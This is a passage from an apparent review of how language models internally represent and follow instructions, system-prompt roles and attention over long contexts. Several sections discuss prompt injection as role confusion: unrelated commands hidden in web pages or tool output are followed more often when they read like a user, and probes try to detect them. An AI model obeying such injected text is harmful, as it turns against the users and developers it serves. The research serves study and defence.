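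All six constraints come from IFEval, a benchmark of 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check. Sun and colleagues chose these six because the other kinds gave vectors too weak to use. Their account therefore covers constraints that one direction captures fairly well, and may not apply to the other kinds.

### Signs of the coming answer

If a model forms an internal summary of its instructions, its hidden states might also indicate whether it is about to follow them. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained linear probes on these states to separate successes from failures. For new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. On types of instruction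 missing from the training data, the probes did little better than guessing. The direction the probes found depended on how a prompt was phrased, and pushing hidden states along it improved adherence only slightly. These results are poor evidence for a general internal signal of compliance.

Later work probed hidden states near the start of the reply. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate linear probe at every layer and at each template token between the instruction and the reply, to predict whether the model will succeed. One baseline predicts success from the prompt's word count alone, to check whether the probes have learned more than that longer prompts are harder. For length instructions, *LARFT* (2026) decoded the eventual length of a reply from the hidden state at the first generated token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the early layers contained almost no information about length,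 but it appeared sharply around layer 10. The model therefore has some estimate of the length before it writes the rest of the reply. However, the probe predicts the actual length, so it may pick up how long an answer the question needs as well as the length specified in the instruction.

### One summary, or a new one for each step?

A summary at the end of the instruction may be enough for a model to produce an antonym, but an instruction like "Answer only in French" has to apply for hundreds of tokens. To keep following it, the model could attend directly to the original words, use the summary, or rebuild a usable representation whenever it needs one.

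Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found evidence of rebuilding. They gave Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) each task as a set of question-and-answer pairs, such as a word and its antonym, followed by a new question. Earlier work had found that the hidden state at the colon just before the answer can act as a task vector, meaning that copying it into a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

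The researchers also copied the states of other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" that opens each question. For most tasks, this had almost no effect. Yet a linear classifier could use those same tokens to identify the task, out of 14, almost perfectly. Information identifying the task persisted through the context, but a form that could drive the answer appeared mainly just before the answer. Qwen3 models gave broadly similar results.

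A single task vector was enough for some tasks that repeat one operation or work on a list, but in others its effect weakened with each further output. When successive items required different tasks, it worked only for the first. The vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers, but copying those vectors alone didn't fully restore performance.

This appears to conflict with the finding that OLMo-2 summarises an instruction as soon as it ends, but the two experiments test different positions and different kinds of prompt. A list of examples has no point at which the instruction is complete, and the model may infer a task from examples differently from how it reads a written command. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted task vectors from both kinds of prompt and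 found that they relied on different but partly overlapping sets of attention heads. Li, Campbell and colleagues also mostly patched one token at one layer. Because of superadditivity, a token that seemed inert in their tests might contribute in combination with others.

In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a modified copy of Qwen3.5-9B to interpret the original model's hidden states and list the written instructions in its prompt. This interpreter receives the layer-16 states at the last 128 tokens of a reply, but not the prompt. On average it recovered 76.7 per cent of the instructions, according to a judge model that the researchers had calibrated against human ratings.

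They then kept the reply fixed and recomputed its hidden states while preventing its tokens from attending to the prompt. Recovery fell to 53.8 per cent. What remains can come only from the words of the reply, and GPT-5.5, reading just those words, recovered a similar 59 per cent. The fall was small for ordinary requests, where the reply makes the request obvious, and much larger where it doesn't:

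| Kind of prompt | Normal attention | Prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 97.7 | 93.0 |
| Role, style and format constraints | 76.1 | 48.1 |
| Hidden objectives | 64.6 | 32.8 |
| Injected instructions | 68.5 | 41.2 |

These figures suggest that tokens in the reply keep drawing information about constraints from the prompt, even when the constraints aren't evident from the reply's text. They don't show whether those tokens attend to the original words or to a summary elsewhere in the prompt, because the block cuts off both. The interpreter had never been given hidden states from a blocked run, which may also explain part of the drop. The interpreter also recovered many instructions from harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-9B had refused, so an instruction can be recoverable even when the model isn't following it.

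The three ways of holding an instruction are compatible. The evidence fits a model that keeps the original words in its cache, condenses them into a summary at the end of a sentence or instruction, and draws on the words, the summary, or both as it writes. How much the model relies on each probably varies with the instruction. An early summary is unlikely to be enough on its own for a constraint that must hold throughout a long answer.

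### What patching can miss

Much of this account rests on patching, whose results depend on which prompts are compared and what is measured. Comparing "Answer only in French" with "Answer only in English" cancels everything the two instructions share, including any representation of the fact that the prompt restricts the language. Comparing the French instruction with no instruction keeps that shared part but also picks up differences in length and wording. The gap between "Vous" and "You" measures one choice at the start of a reply, so it can't show whether the tenth sentence will be in French. If the clean and corrupted runs differ little on the measure, the score has a small denominator, and an unimportant change can make it large. Heimersheim and Nanda, whose methodological advice Abdelsalam and colleagues follow, treat a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up,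 not as a full explanation of the model's method.

Removing a component can make it look less important than it normally is, or hide its contribution altogether, if backup components compensate. When Wang and colleagues (2023) disabled the heads that GPT-2 Small used to copy a name into its answer, other heads took over part of the job. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run avoids this problem but, like steering, shows only that the activation is sufficient to produce the behavior.

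Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the effects of all components at once from gradients, a shortcut known as attribution patching. If M is the measure, a the activation and δ the change that the patch would make, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The shortcut keeps only the first term, which assumes that the output responds linearly. The main part of the error is the term with H, which contains the second derivatives of M with respect to a. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces this error mainly to the layers after the patched component. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it, so correcting for the component's curvature made the estimates worse.

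They check the estimate by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first. If the ratio is close to 0, the estimate is probably sound, and if it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Calculating the second term in several small steps for the doubtful components reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

Sun and colleagues needed about 20 days of computation to test individual neurons in the 13-billion-parameter Llama by exact weight patching, and 28 seconds with a gradient estimate. The two methods' lists of the 1,000 most important neurons shared only 49 per cent of their entries, compared with 80 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model.

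## How does a model represent that text came from the system?

An instruction's authority is separate from its content. "Answer only in French" means the same thing whoever typed it, but a model that ranks system instructions above user instructions has to treat it differently when it comes from a developer than when it comes from a user. The words start out as the same vectors in both cases, so the difference must come from the role markers, the position of the text, or the way it is written.

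Only the role markers are meant to determine whether text counts as coming from the system. In the models researchers have examined, the markers do affect how the network represents the text, but the text's position and style often affect it more. There is less evidence about the system role than about other roles, and it comes mainly from short texts.

### Probes that can learn only the tag

A probe trained on ordinary chats can't separate role from style, because user messages read like requests and system prompts read like rules. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by putting the same text in every role. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from general web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool (material that outside software returns to the model) and the model's private reasoning.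 This gave 1,250 sequences per model. The words are identical in all five versions of a passage, so a probe can tell them apart only by how the markers change the hidden states.

At each layer they fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states of the passage's own tokens, leaving out the markers. If h is the hidden state at one token, the classifier gives

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k), where k runs over the roles

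Here w_r is a direction learned for role r, and b_r is a constant. Systemness and Userness are the probabilities this formula gives to the system and user roles. Ye and colleagues mostly report scores from a middle layer. They accepted a probe only if it did well on held-out web text and also identified the roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

The scores add up to 1, and the probe has no option for "none of these", so it assigns a role even to text without any markers.

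### Style against the tag

When Ye and colleagues applied the probes to a chat about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent on average for the reasoning role. With all markers removed, it still scored 83 per cent. When they put the entire chat inside user markers, it scored 85 per cent for the reasoning role and 2 per cent for the user role. The probes had learned only the effect of markers, but the style of the text produced the same pattern without them.

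A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. Each model wrote its own replies, and the researchers then placed each conversation inside tool markers. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for the text that users had written:

| Model | Userness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
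| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Userness stayed between 76 and 88 per cent under tool markers, whereas it would have fallen to about zero if the markers determined the represented role. Text that imitates a role therefore tends to be represented as that role, whatever its markers are.

The markers still had some effect. Near 100 percent, a small change in percentage can be a large change in odds. For gpt-oss-20b, the averages correspond to odds of about 330 to 1 under user markers and 7 to 1 under tool markers. In the other three models, the odds fell by about half or less. The conversations also kept their back-and-forth form inside the tool markers, and that form may have suggested a user.

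Ye and colleagues conclude that a model has a single feature that represents both being tagged as a role and sounding like that role. As they acknowledge in a footnote, their data support only the narrower claim that tags and style push the hidden state along overlapping directions. A model could also record the tag along other directions that style doesn't affect. Fitting a probe to neutral web text would not push it towards those directions, because style never conflicts with the tag in that text.

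The scores have some connection with behaviour. In 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained an unrelated command. It carried out the command in 2 per cent of the trials where the command's Userness score was lowest and 70 per cent where the score was highest.

### Systemness and position

For the system role, position competes with the tag as a cue. Ye and colleagues tested this only in gpt-oss-20b. They took 200 conversations, removed all markers, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt ("You are ChatGPT...") at token 100, with its correct markers. If the markers determined how the model represents the prompt, Systemness should jump at token 100.

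The system prompt scored about 5 per cent on Systemness, much like the unmarked text just before it. Unmarked text at the very beginning scored close to 100 per cent, and the score then fell almost steadily with position. Ye and colleagues suggest that this decline explains an earlier observation that system prompts lose priority as they get longer, because the later parts of a long prompt don't register as system text. *The Illusion of Role Separation* found that fine-tuning can create positional shortcuts of this kind.

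Systemness is lower for text that appears later in the context, but a system prompt's tokens keep their score as the conversation grows, because the causal mask stops later tokens from changing their hidden states. The finding therefore matters most for the later sentences of a long system prompt (nearly all of a 7,000-token prompt lies beyond token 100) and for system messages that a developer adds mid-conversation.

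But the finding may not extend far beyond this experiment, because the system role in gpt-oss is unusual. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Position, Role or Label?* that the system message holds standard lines about the model's identity, the date and the amount of reasoning. Developers put their own instructions in a separate developer message, a role that Ye and colleagues' probes do not include. Since the system message normally comes first and hardly varies, training may have done little to teach gpt-oss-20b to recognize its markers independently of position.

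The probes' training also suggests that position does not always override the tag. To pass the first validity check, a probe had to detect system markers around unseen passages of 1,024 tokens. It would almost certainly have failed if the tag had no effect after the first hundred tokens. Perhaps the markers work when they introduce long passages of neutral text but fail when a system message appears in the middle of a chat.

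Ye and colleagues also ran the test with the system prompt at the start, and Systemness again fell quickly. This result is less informative, because Systemness would fall after the prompt ended even if the tag worked perfectly. The high score of unmarked opening text is also partly a product of the method, since the probe must assign that text to some role.

Some evidence suggests that Systemness is related to which instructions the model follows. In 160 prompts where a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction, the ratio of Systemness to Userness had an AUROC of 0.74 for predicting which one gpt-oss-20b would follow, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

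### The real role against a written label

Laddha and colleagues studied the behaviour of 14 open models, with between 0.6 and 122 billion parameters, without examining their internals. They gave the models incompatible instructions, such as different ways of capitalising the same field names, and used a program to determine which instruction each reply followed.

One of their experiments tests what the real role adds to a written label. An instruction begins with a line such as "Operator policy for this deployment." and appears either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or, word for word, in a user message. A competing instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note comes before or after it. The message order is the same in both versions. The percentages below exclude replies that followed neither instruction.

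When the instruction came first, the Qwen models followed it less often in the system message than in a user message. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B followed it in 10 per cent of replies when it was in the system message and in 37 per cent when it was in a user message. The difference ranged from 5 to 38 percentage points across the Qwen 3 models and from 5 to 25 across the newer Qwen 3.5 models.

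The two gpt-oss models behaved differently. When the instruction came first, the role of the message containing it made almost no difference overall. When the instruction came last, the models followed it in about 88 per cent of replies if it was in the developer message, but in only 54 to 63 per cent if it was in a user message.

Part of the loss may be a side effect of the chat templates, which write descriptions of the available tools into the system or developer turn. An instruction in the real role therefore sits beside those descriptions, while a labelled one comes after them. Every model, including gpt-oss, lost 6 to 49 points when the task was to call a tool or write a file. No model showed a clear loss in formatting tasks, which offer no tools for the task itself. But the tool descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss gained 19 to 26 points from the real role in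 tasks about the order of steps and about refusing an action, which also involve tools.

The two studies agree that a system tag doesn't guarantee authority and that position matters a great deal, but their findings on what position does fit together less well. If authority simply followed Systemness, moving an instruction later in the context should weaken it. In gpt-oss, moving the developer message from first to last raised its success by 12 to 20 points, whereas moving the labelled user message last lowered it by 2 to 16. A late role marker clearly affected gpt-oss-20b's choices, although a late system marker had no visible effect on the probe in the same model.

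These results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns the system role and the other the developer role. The gpt-oss models in Laddha and colleagues' tests also reasoned at length before answering. They could have inferred which message had priority during that reasoning, even if their internal representations of the instruction's words only weakly indicated where they came from.

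Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that gpt-oss-20b responds to the channel in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of conflicting constraints and tested each pair both split between the system and user messages and together in a single user message. Putting a constraint in the system message raised compliance with it by 20 points in gpt-oss-20b and 45 in Gemma-4-31B, but lowered compliance by 26 and 29 points in two Llama models and by 15 in Qwen2.5-7B.

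The drops may have little to do with the system role, because this comparison also moves the two constraints into separate messages. Laddha and colleagues found that models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72 to 95 per cent of the time when both were in one message, and that separating the lines lowered that rate by 20 to 61 points. If the same holds for Balp-Straffon and colleagues' constraints, separating them could produce the drops even if the system role had no effect. The gains for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B would then understate what the system role adds.

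### A stronger mark for the model's own messages

A different test of models' internal representations suggests that role markers can have a strong and lasting effect, though mostly for the assistant role. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text at the same point in a conversation as an assistant, user or system message in 25 open models. In 13 of the models, the internal representation of the assistant version was separate from the other two, which were close together.

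They also measured how well a difference between two versions lasts from the first third of the message to the last third:

share kept = √(C_last / C_first)

C is the part of the squared difference between hidden states that similar texts have in common. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the other two kept 0.99 of its size by the end of the message, while the difference between the system and user versions kept only 0.50. For comparison, the difference made by changing one ordinary word in the sentence before the text kept 0.39. With style and position held constant, the difference between system and user text was small even before it faded. Designs that build the role into every token's embedding aim to prevent this fading.

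This test shows that a tag can have a large effect when nothing conflicts with it. Style never conflicts with the tag here, so the result is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh a tag.

This evidence is partly causal, unlike the probe scores. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Li, Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states of the model's own message, replacing their values along eight directions per layer with those from the user version. The rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less in all six models they edited. Changing eight random directions had much less effect.

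In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly at the tokens that close the message. Role probes leave out these tokens. If models handle the system role the same way, they could identify an instruction's source by attending to its markers, and low Systemness at the instruction's own words would be weak evidence that its origin had been lost. This remains a guess because the experiment concerned the model's own role.

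### How far the probe scores can be trusted

A linear probe can measure a role only if the model represents it along a fairly consistent direction. In an online write-up, Ye and colleagues report that user and assistant text were clearly separable in every model they tested, but reasoning text was separable less often. They describe gpt-oss-20b, the model used in the position experiment, as especially good at separating all the roles, which makes it well suited to probing. In another model, a probe might find no clear system direction even if the model tracks the system role in some other way. Ye and colleagues defend the linear assumption by pointing out that the scores predict behaviour and that tags, style and plain statements about who is speaking all shift the scores in the same way.

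In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested role probes under tighter controls. They trained new probes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and measured the Systemness of outside material inside a user message. For each model, 2,000 of these texts contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's task, and 1,000 were harmless. All the texts used the same template, so the probes could not separate the two groups by layout.

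The separation was modest, with an AUROC of 0.71 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. The AUROC was higher for instructions that the model went on to follow (0.82 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma) than for those it did not (0.63 and 0.76). A score based on attention from the final position did better on the instructions that were followed, with 0.95 for Qwen and 0.89 for Gemma.

These figures don't show that matching the templates made the probes worse. Gupta and Tembey no longer had the exact configuration behind their earlier scores, so they could not isolate the effect of the template. They also measured Systemness in user messages, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured Userness in tool messages. The higher scores for successful instructions are consistent with system-like text having more influence. But the researchers had strengthened some of the instructions after a first version failed, including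 234 of the 569 that Gemma followed, and the new wording could have raised both the Systemness and the chance of success.

A probe that detects a source also doesn't show that the model has judged whether the source has the authority to give orders. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) originally reported that models recognised false claims of authority and acted on them anyway. Its second version withdraws that interpretation and claims only that cues about the source can be decoded from the activations. Steering had no effect on behaviour in 1,895 trials, which could mean that the cues don't affect behaviour or that the intervention was too weak to show that they do.

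For long conversations, the most serious limitation is that Ye and colleagues trained their probes on passages of at most 1,024 tokens. In their position test, they inserted the system prompt at token 100. Hidden states at token 10,000 may differ from those in the training data simply because of their position or the amount of text before them. A low Systemness there could therefore result from using the probe on contexts longer than those it was trained on. Measuring Systemness reliably at that length would require probes trained and checked on much longer contexts.

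## How much attention does the system prompt receive as the context grows?

Attention to the system prompt tends to fall as the context grows, but some heads could keep a large share of their attention on the prompt over tens of thousands of tokens. Few researchers have measured attention to system prompts directly, so much of the evidence comes from theory and from experiments with other kinds of text.

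### Dilution and selective heads

Attention mass on the prompt, π, adds up one head's weights on the prompt's tokens. If the prompt has P tokens, the rest of the context has n, and every token gets the same score, then

π = P / (P + n)

A 500-token prompt gets 25 per cent of the attention when n is 1,500 and about 1 per cent when n is 50,000. Xiang argues from this calculation that drift results from the growth of the context itself, not from any particular pattern of dialogue.

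Now suppose the head's queries match the prompt's keys better than other keys, so that each prompt token scores Δ higher than each of the other tokens. The softmax multiplies the prompt's weight by e^Δ:

π = P e^Δ / (P e^Δ + n)

The system prompt keeps half of the attention if its tokens' scores before the softmax exceed those of the other tokens by Δ = ln(n/P), where P is the number of prompt tokens and n is the number of other tokens. For 500 prompt tokens and 50,000 others, Δ is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the number of other tokens grows tenfold, Δ must rise by only about 2.3. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that Δ must grow logarithmically with context length for the prompt to keep any fixed share of the attention.

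A trained model can't increase Δ without limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded attention scores, so every attention weight must approach zero as the context grows. How soon this matters depends on the bound. If the advantage in the example stays at 4.6, the prompt's share falls from a half at 50,000 other tokens to 9 per cent at 500,000. With an advantage of 10, the prompt would keep half of the attention up to 11 million tokens, far beyond Claude's window of 1 million. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very long contexts to this dispersion of attention. One remedy it considers is to multiply the scores by a factor proportional to log N, which widens the gap between high and low scores as the context grows.

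### Plateaus and drops in Llama 2

Li and colleagues tracked π, the system prompt's share of attention, in one head of LLaMA2-7B (layer 24, head 11) over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant within each of the tested chatbot's replies but dropped sharply between one reply and the next.

In this head, nearly all of the decline in the prompt's share came between replies, when the other speaker's message entered the context. Uniform dilution doesn't predict this, because P/(P + n) doesn't depend on who wrote the other tokens. If dilution were uniform, a 100-token reply should lower the prompt's share about as much as a 100-token user message.

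This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one head in a model with a 4,096-token window. Li and colleagues measured the drift in behaviour mainly in the 70-billion-parameter version, and they report only that attention and adherence fall together. The plateau also fits poorly with Kutomanov's finding that GPT-4o mini follows rules less well as a single answer gets longer. The pattern may differ in other heads, or something besides attention to the rules may cause that decline.

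Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every weighted sum of its members with positive weights. Attention weights are positive, so an attention head's output is such a sum, apart from the learned matrices the head applies. Li and colleagues assume that the prompt's token vectors lie close to a low-dimensional cone and that these matrices map the cone into itself. They then prove that the tokens a simplified transformer generates from the prompt stay approximately inside the cone.

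User messages come from outside and can point in new directions, so the smallest cone that contains both the prompt and the user's tokens expands. If user tokens were random directions in a space with D dimensions, the cone would fill the whole space with probability 1 − η once their number reached

n ≥ 4D + 2 ln(1/η)

In the 70-billion-parameter model, D is 8,192, so a 99 per cent guarantee would require about 32,800 user tokens, eight times the model's context window. The cone can still expand a lot before it fills the space. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that real user messages are not random directions. Their simplified transformer also leaves out MLPs and normalisation.

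A bigger gap in the argument is that the theorem restricts the directions of hidden states but not the prompt's share of attention. If the model's replies have hidden states similar to the prompt's, they might draw attention away from it especially well, and π could fall while the cone stayed the same. The argument gives a possible reason why a user's text would draw more attention away from the prompt than the model's own text, but the plateau doesn't follow from it.

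### Competition from other text

The content of the added text may matter more than who wrote it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context that ended with a question asking for the code. Liu varied the surrounding text while keeping the context length and the sentence's position fixed. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 per cent of questions correctly at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With other statements about secret codes as filler, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent.

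Statements that gave a different code for the same word caused most of the drop in accuracy. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered at least 97 per cent of questions correctly when there were no such statements, and between 25 and 52 per cent when there was at least one. Statements that shared only the format had little effect.

Liu also measured attention to the correct sentence in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention mass explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, depending on the model. The logarithm of the context length explained 2 to 8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct answer lost almost no probability until the mass fell to about 0.35, and then performance deteriorated quickly. If system prompts behave similarly, a model's attention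 to its instructions could fall considerably before its behaviour changed.

Liu did not manipulate the attention weights, so the results don't show that lower attention caused the errors. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that raising attention to function tokens by 16 to 24 per cent had no effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA. It also reports that how quickly average attention declined did not predict how well different models retrieved facts. Liu measured how much a few selected heads attend to the relevant sentence, which averages over many positions may miss.

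Theory also suggests that competition can matter more than length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the highest score among the distractors, which tends to rise with their number, N. Accuracy stays at a fixed level only if the relevant text's score advantage grows at least in proportion to √(log N). N counts only effective distractors, so 10,000 irrelevant tokens may matter less than a few sentences that are easily confused with the relevant text.

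Although a system prompt differs from a secret code, conversations often contain text that competes with the prompt. A user may ask for another style, or the model's earlier replies may already have broken the instruction. This competition could explain why compliance fell so fast in Robinette and colleagues' conversations when every earlier reply broke the instruction, but they did not measure attention.

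An instruction can also compete with a habit from training. In the Stroop task, a person sees colour words in coloured ink, such as "RED" in blue, and must name the ink colour. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave this task to language models in a 2026 study published in PNAS Nexus. According to the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o's accuracy on mismatched lists was 91 per cent with 5 words, 57 per cent with 10 and 15 per cent with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24 per cent with 40. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. Accuracy remained excellent when word and colour matched, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*.

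Leins and colleagues cite this study as a mechanistic explanation for persona drift. But the study reports accuracy scores, not attention weights, so it doesn't show whether the models attended less to the instruction as the lists grew. Longer lists also require a model to locate more colours in an image. A model could have trouble doing this and still score well on lists where the words match their colours, because reading the words gives the right answer.

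*CogBattery* (2026) used a text version of the task, which removes the visual difficulty, and still found strong interference. The models' accuracy fell from 93 per cent on matching items to 56 per cent on mismatched ones, while humans' fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Models with at least 27 billion parameters had a much weaker tendency to answer with the word itself, which counts against the conclusion in Patel, Wang and Fan's abstract that transformer attention is fundamentally limited in this respect.

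### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token in the context, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave the start-of-text marker at least 80 per cent of their attention on average. These made up 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73 per cent in the 70-billion version and 78 per cent in the 405-billion version.

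Attention to the start marker can't carry information about the instructions, because the marker comes before the system prompt and the causal mask prevents its hidden states from depending on later tokens. In a model without a start marker, the sink forms on the first token, which can't reflect the rest of the prompt either.

Sinks are useful because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't switch off completely. It can come close by putting its weight on a token with a small value vector, which adds little to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest. They argue that sinks stop information from different tokens blurring together over many layers. In their experiments with small models, sinks became more common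 as the training contexts got longer and hardly formed with contexts of 128 tokens.

A sink can badly distort a measurement of attention to the prompt. If it takes a share σ of the attention and the head spreads the rest evenly, the prompt's share is about

π = (1 − σ) × P / (P + n)

With σ at 0.8, the 500-token prompt gets 5 per cent of the attention when n is 1,500 and 0.2 per cent when n is 50,000. Counting the sink as part of the prompt changes these figures to 85 and 80.2 per cent, so a nearly constant total can hide a 25-fold fall in attention to the instructions themselves. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that the combined attention to the start marker, system prompt and template fell only slightly in most of six safety classifiers as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words, but a sink could explain this stability.

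*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by counting the first three tokens separately. Removing part of an agent's history increased its attention to the system tokens and reduced its attention to corresponding tokens in its own earlier replies. The paper averages attention over all heads in the final layer, which could hide larger changes in individual heads.

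Attention is uneven within the instructions as well. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) plots attention along an instruction of about 1,850 tokens that an automatic prompt optimiser wrote. In the three layers examined, most of the attention went to the task statement at the start and the format rule at the end, and little went to the detailed criteria in between. The model may still use those criteria, since the closing tokens can contain information from everything before them.

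Some attention sinks do contribute to a head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of head with the same attention pattern in transformers that process images. Some heads attended to a token with a tiny value vector and changed almost nothing, while others attended to a token with an ordinary value vector and added the same content at many positions. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the sink's value vector was small and pointed away from those of meaningful tokens, so even a weak contribution may counteract other information. Xiang also finds that attention weights are a misleading guide to how much of a prompt the model retains.

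Findings about attention sinks in Llama 3.1 may not apply to every current model. *Attention Drift* (2026) notes that developers designed Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss to suppress these sinks.

### The advantage of coming first

Researchers use attention rollout to estimate how much a token influences the final position through all layers. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, so unlike attention mass, it includes influence that passes through intermediate tokens.

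The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage. Because information can only move forwards through the text, the share of the final state attributed to the earliest tokens grows with each layer. In 2025 Xinyi Wu and colleagues proved that, in a transformer with only attention layers, influence concentrates entirely on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the positional encoding.

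Real models don't show this collapse. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the discrepancy to residual connections, the additions that form the residual stream. They replace each layer's attention matrix A with

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged, and λ is the relative size of the attention update. In a context of two tokens where the second gives half its attention to the first in every layer, the second token's influence on its own final state is (1 − λ/2)^L after L layers. Without residual connections, λ is 1 and almost nothing is left after 32 layers. If λ is 0.1, about 19 per cent remains. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows without limit, influence collapses onto the first token only if the sum of λ over all layers is infinite.

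At realistic depths, the theory predicts a U-shaped curve, in which early and late tokens have more influence than those in the middle. With residual connections, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.91 for BLOOM-176B and 0.88 for MPT-7B with a gradient-based measure of how strongly each input token affects the next-token probability. Without residual connections, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.43.

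Positional encodings usually have the opposite effect, favouring recent tokens. The models in these experiments use ALiBi, which lowers an attention score as the distance between two tokens grows. Llama and Qwen models use rotary encodings, which rotate parts of each query and key by angles proportional to their positions. These parts line up when a matching query and key are close together and become misaligned as the distance grows, which tends to favour nearby tokens. But the parts that rotate slowly change little over thousands of tokens, so a head that relies on them can still match a distant prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues' results for finite depths do not cover rotary encodings.

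If the U-shape holds more widely, the start of a system prompt benefits from its position, but a prompt of several thousand tokens may extend well into the weaker middle of the curve. The curves are averages over ordinary web text, so they indicate a tendency of the architecture, not how a model treats a particular instruction.

### Layers that cannot see the prompt

Some models save computation by combining full-attention layers with sliding-window layers, in which each position attends only to the most recent w tokens. If w is 1,000, a sliding-window layer at token 50,000 can attend only to tokens 49,001 through 50,000, so its attention mass on a system prompt at the start of the context is exactly zero, however relevant the prompt is.

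Information can move through a stack of sliding-window layers by at most w − 1 positions per layer, so twenty layers with a window of 1,000 could carry it 19,980 tokens. In that example, information from the prompt can reach token 50,000 only by passing through at least one full-attention layer, either at that token or at an earlier one that later layers can attend to. Averaging π over all layers would mix heads that can't attend to the prompt with heads that can but attend to other tokens.

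Even full-attention layers may not need to read the whole context for every token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) lets Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B choose whether to attend to the full context, one region of it, or only their own recent output. On 15 long-context tasks, this reduced the resources used by full attention during generation by 46 per cent for Gemma and 20 per cent for Qwen, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points respectively. These results suggest that a model can generate many tokens without attending directly to distant text, although long-context tasks don't necessarily test instructions that apply to every sentence.

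Individual heads also differ in how far back they attend. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that only a small minority of heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were good at retrieving distant tokens, and nearly all of these were in the second half of the layers. They were nearly the same heads from one document to another. The other heads relied mainly on nearby text or on sinks. A model could therefore follow its system prompt through a few heads even if the average head gave the prompt almost no attention.

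### Removing the prompt from the cache

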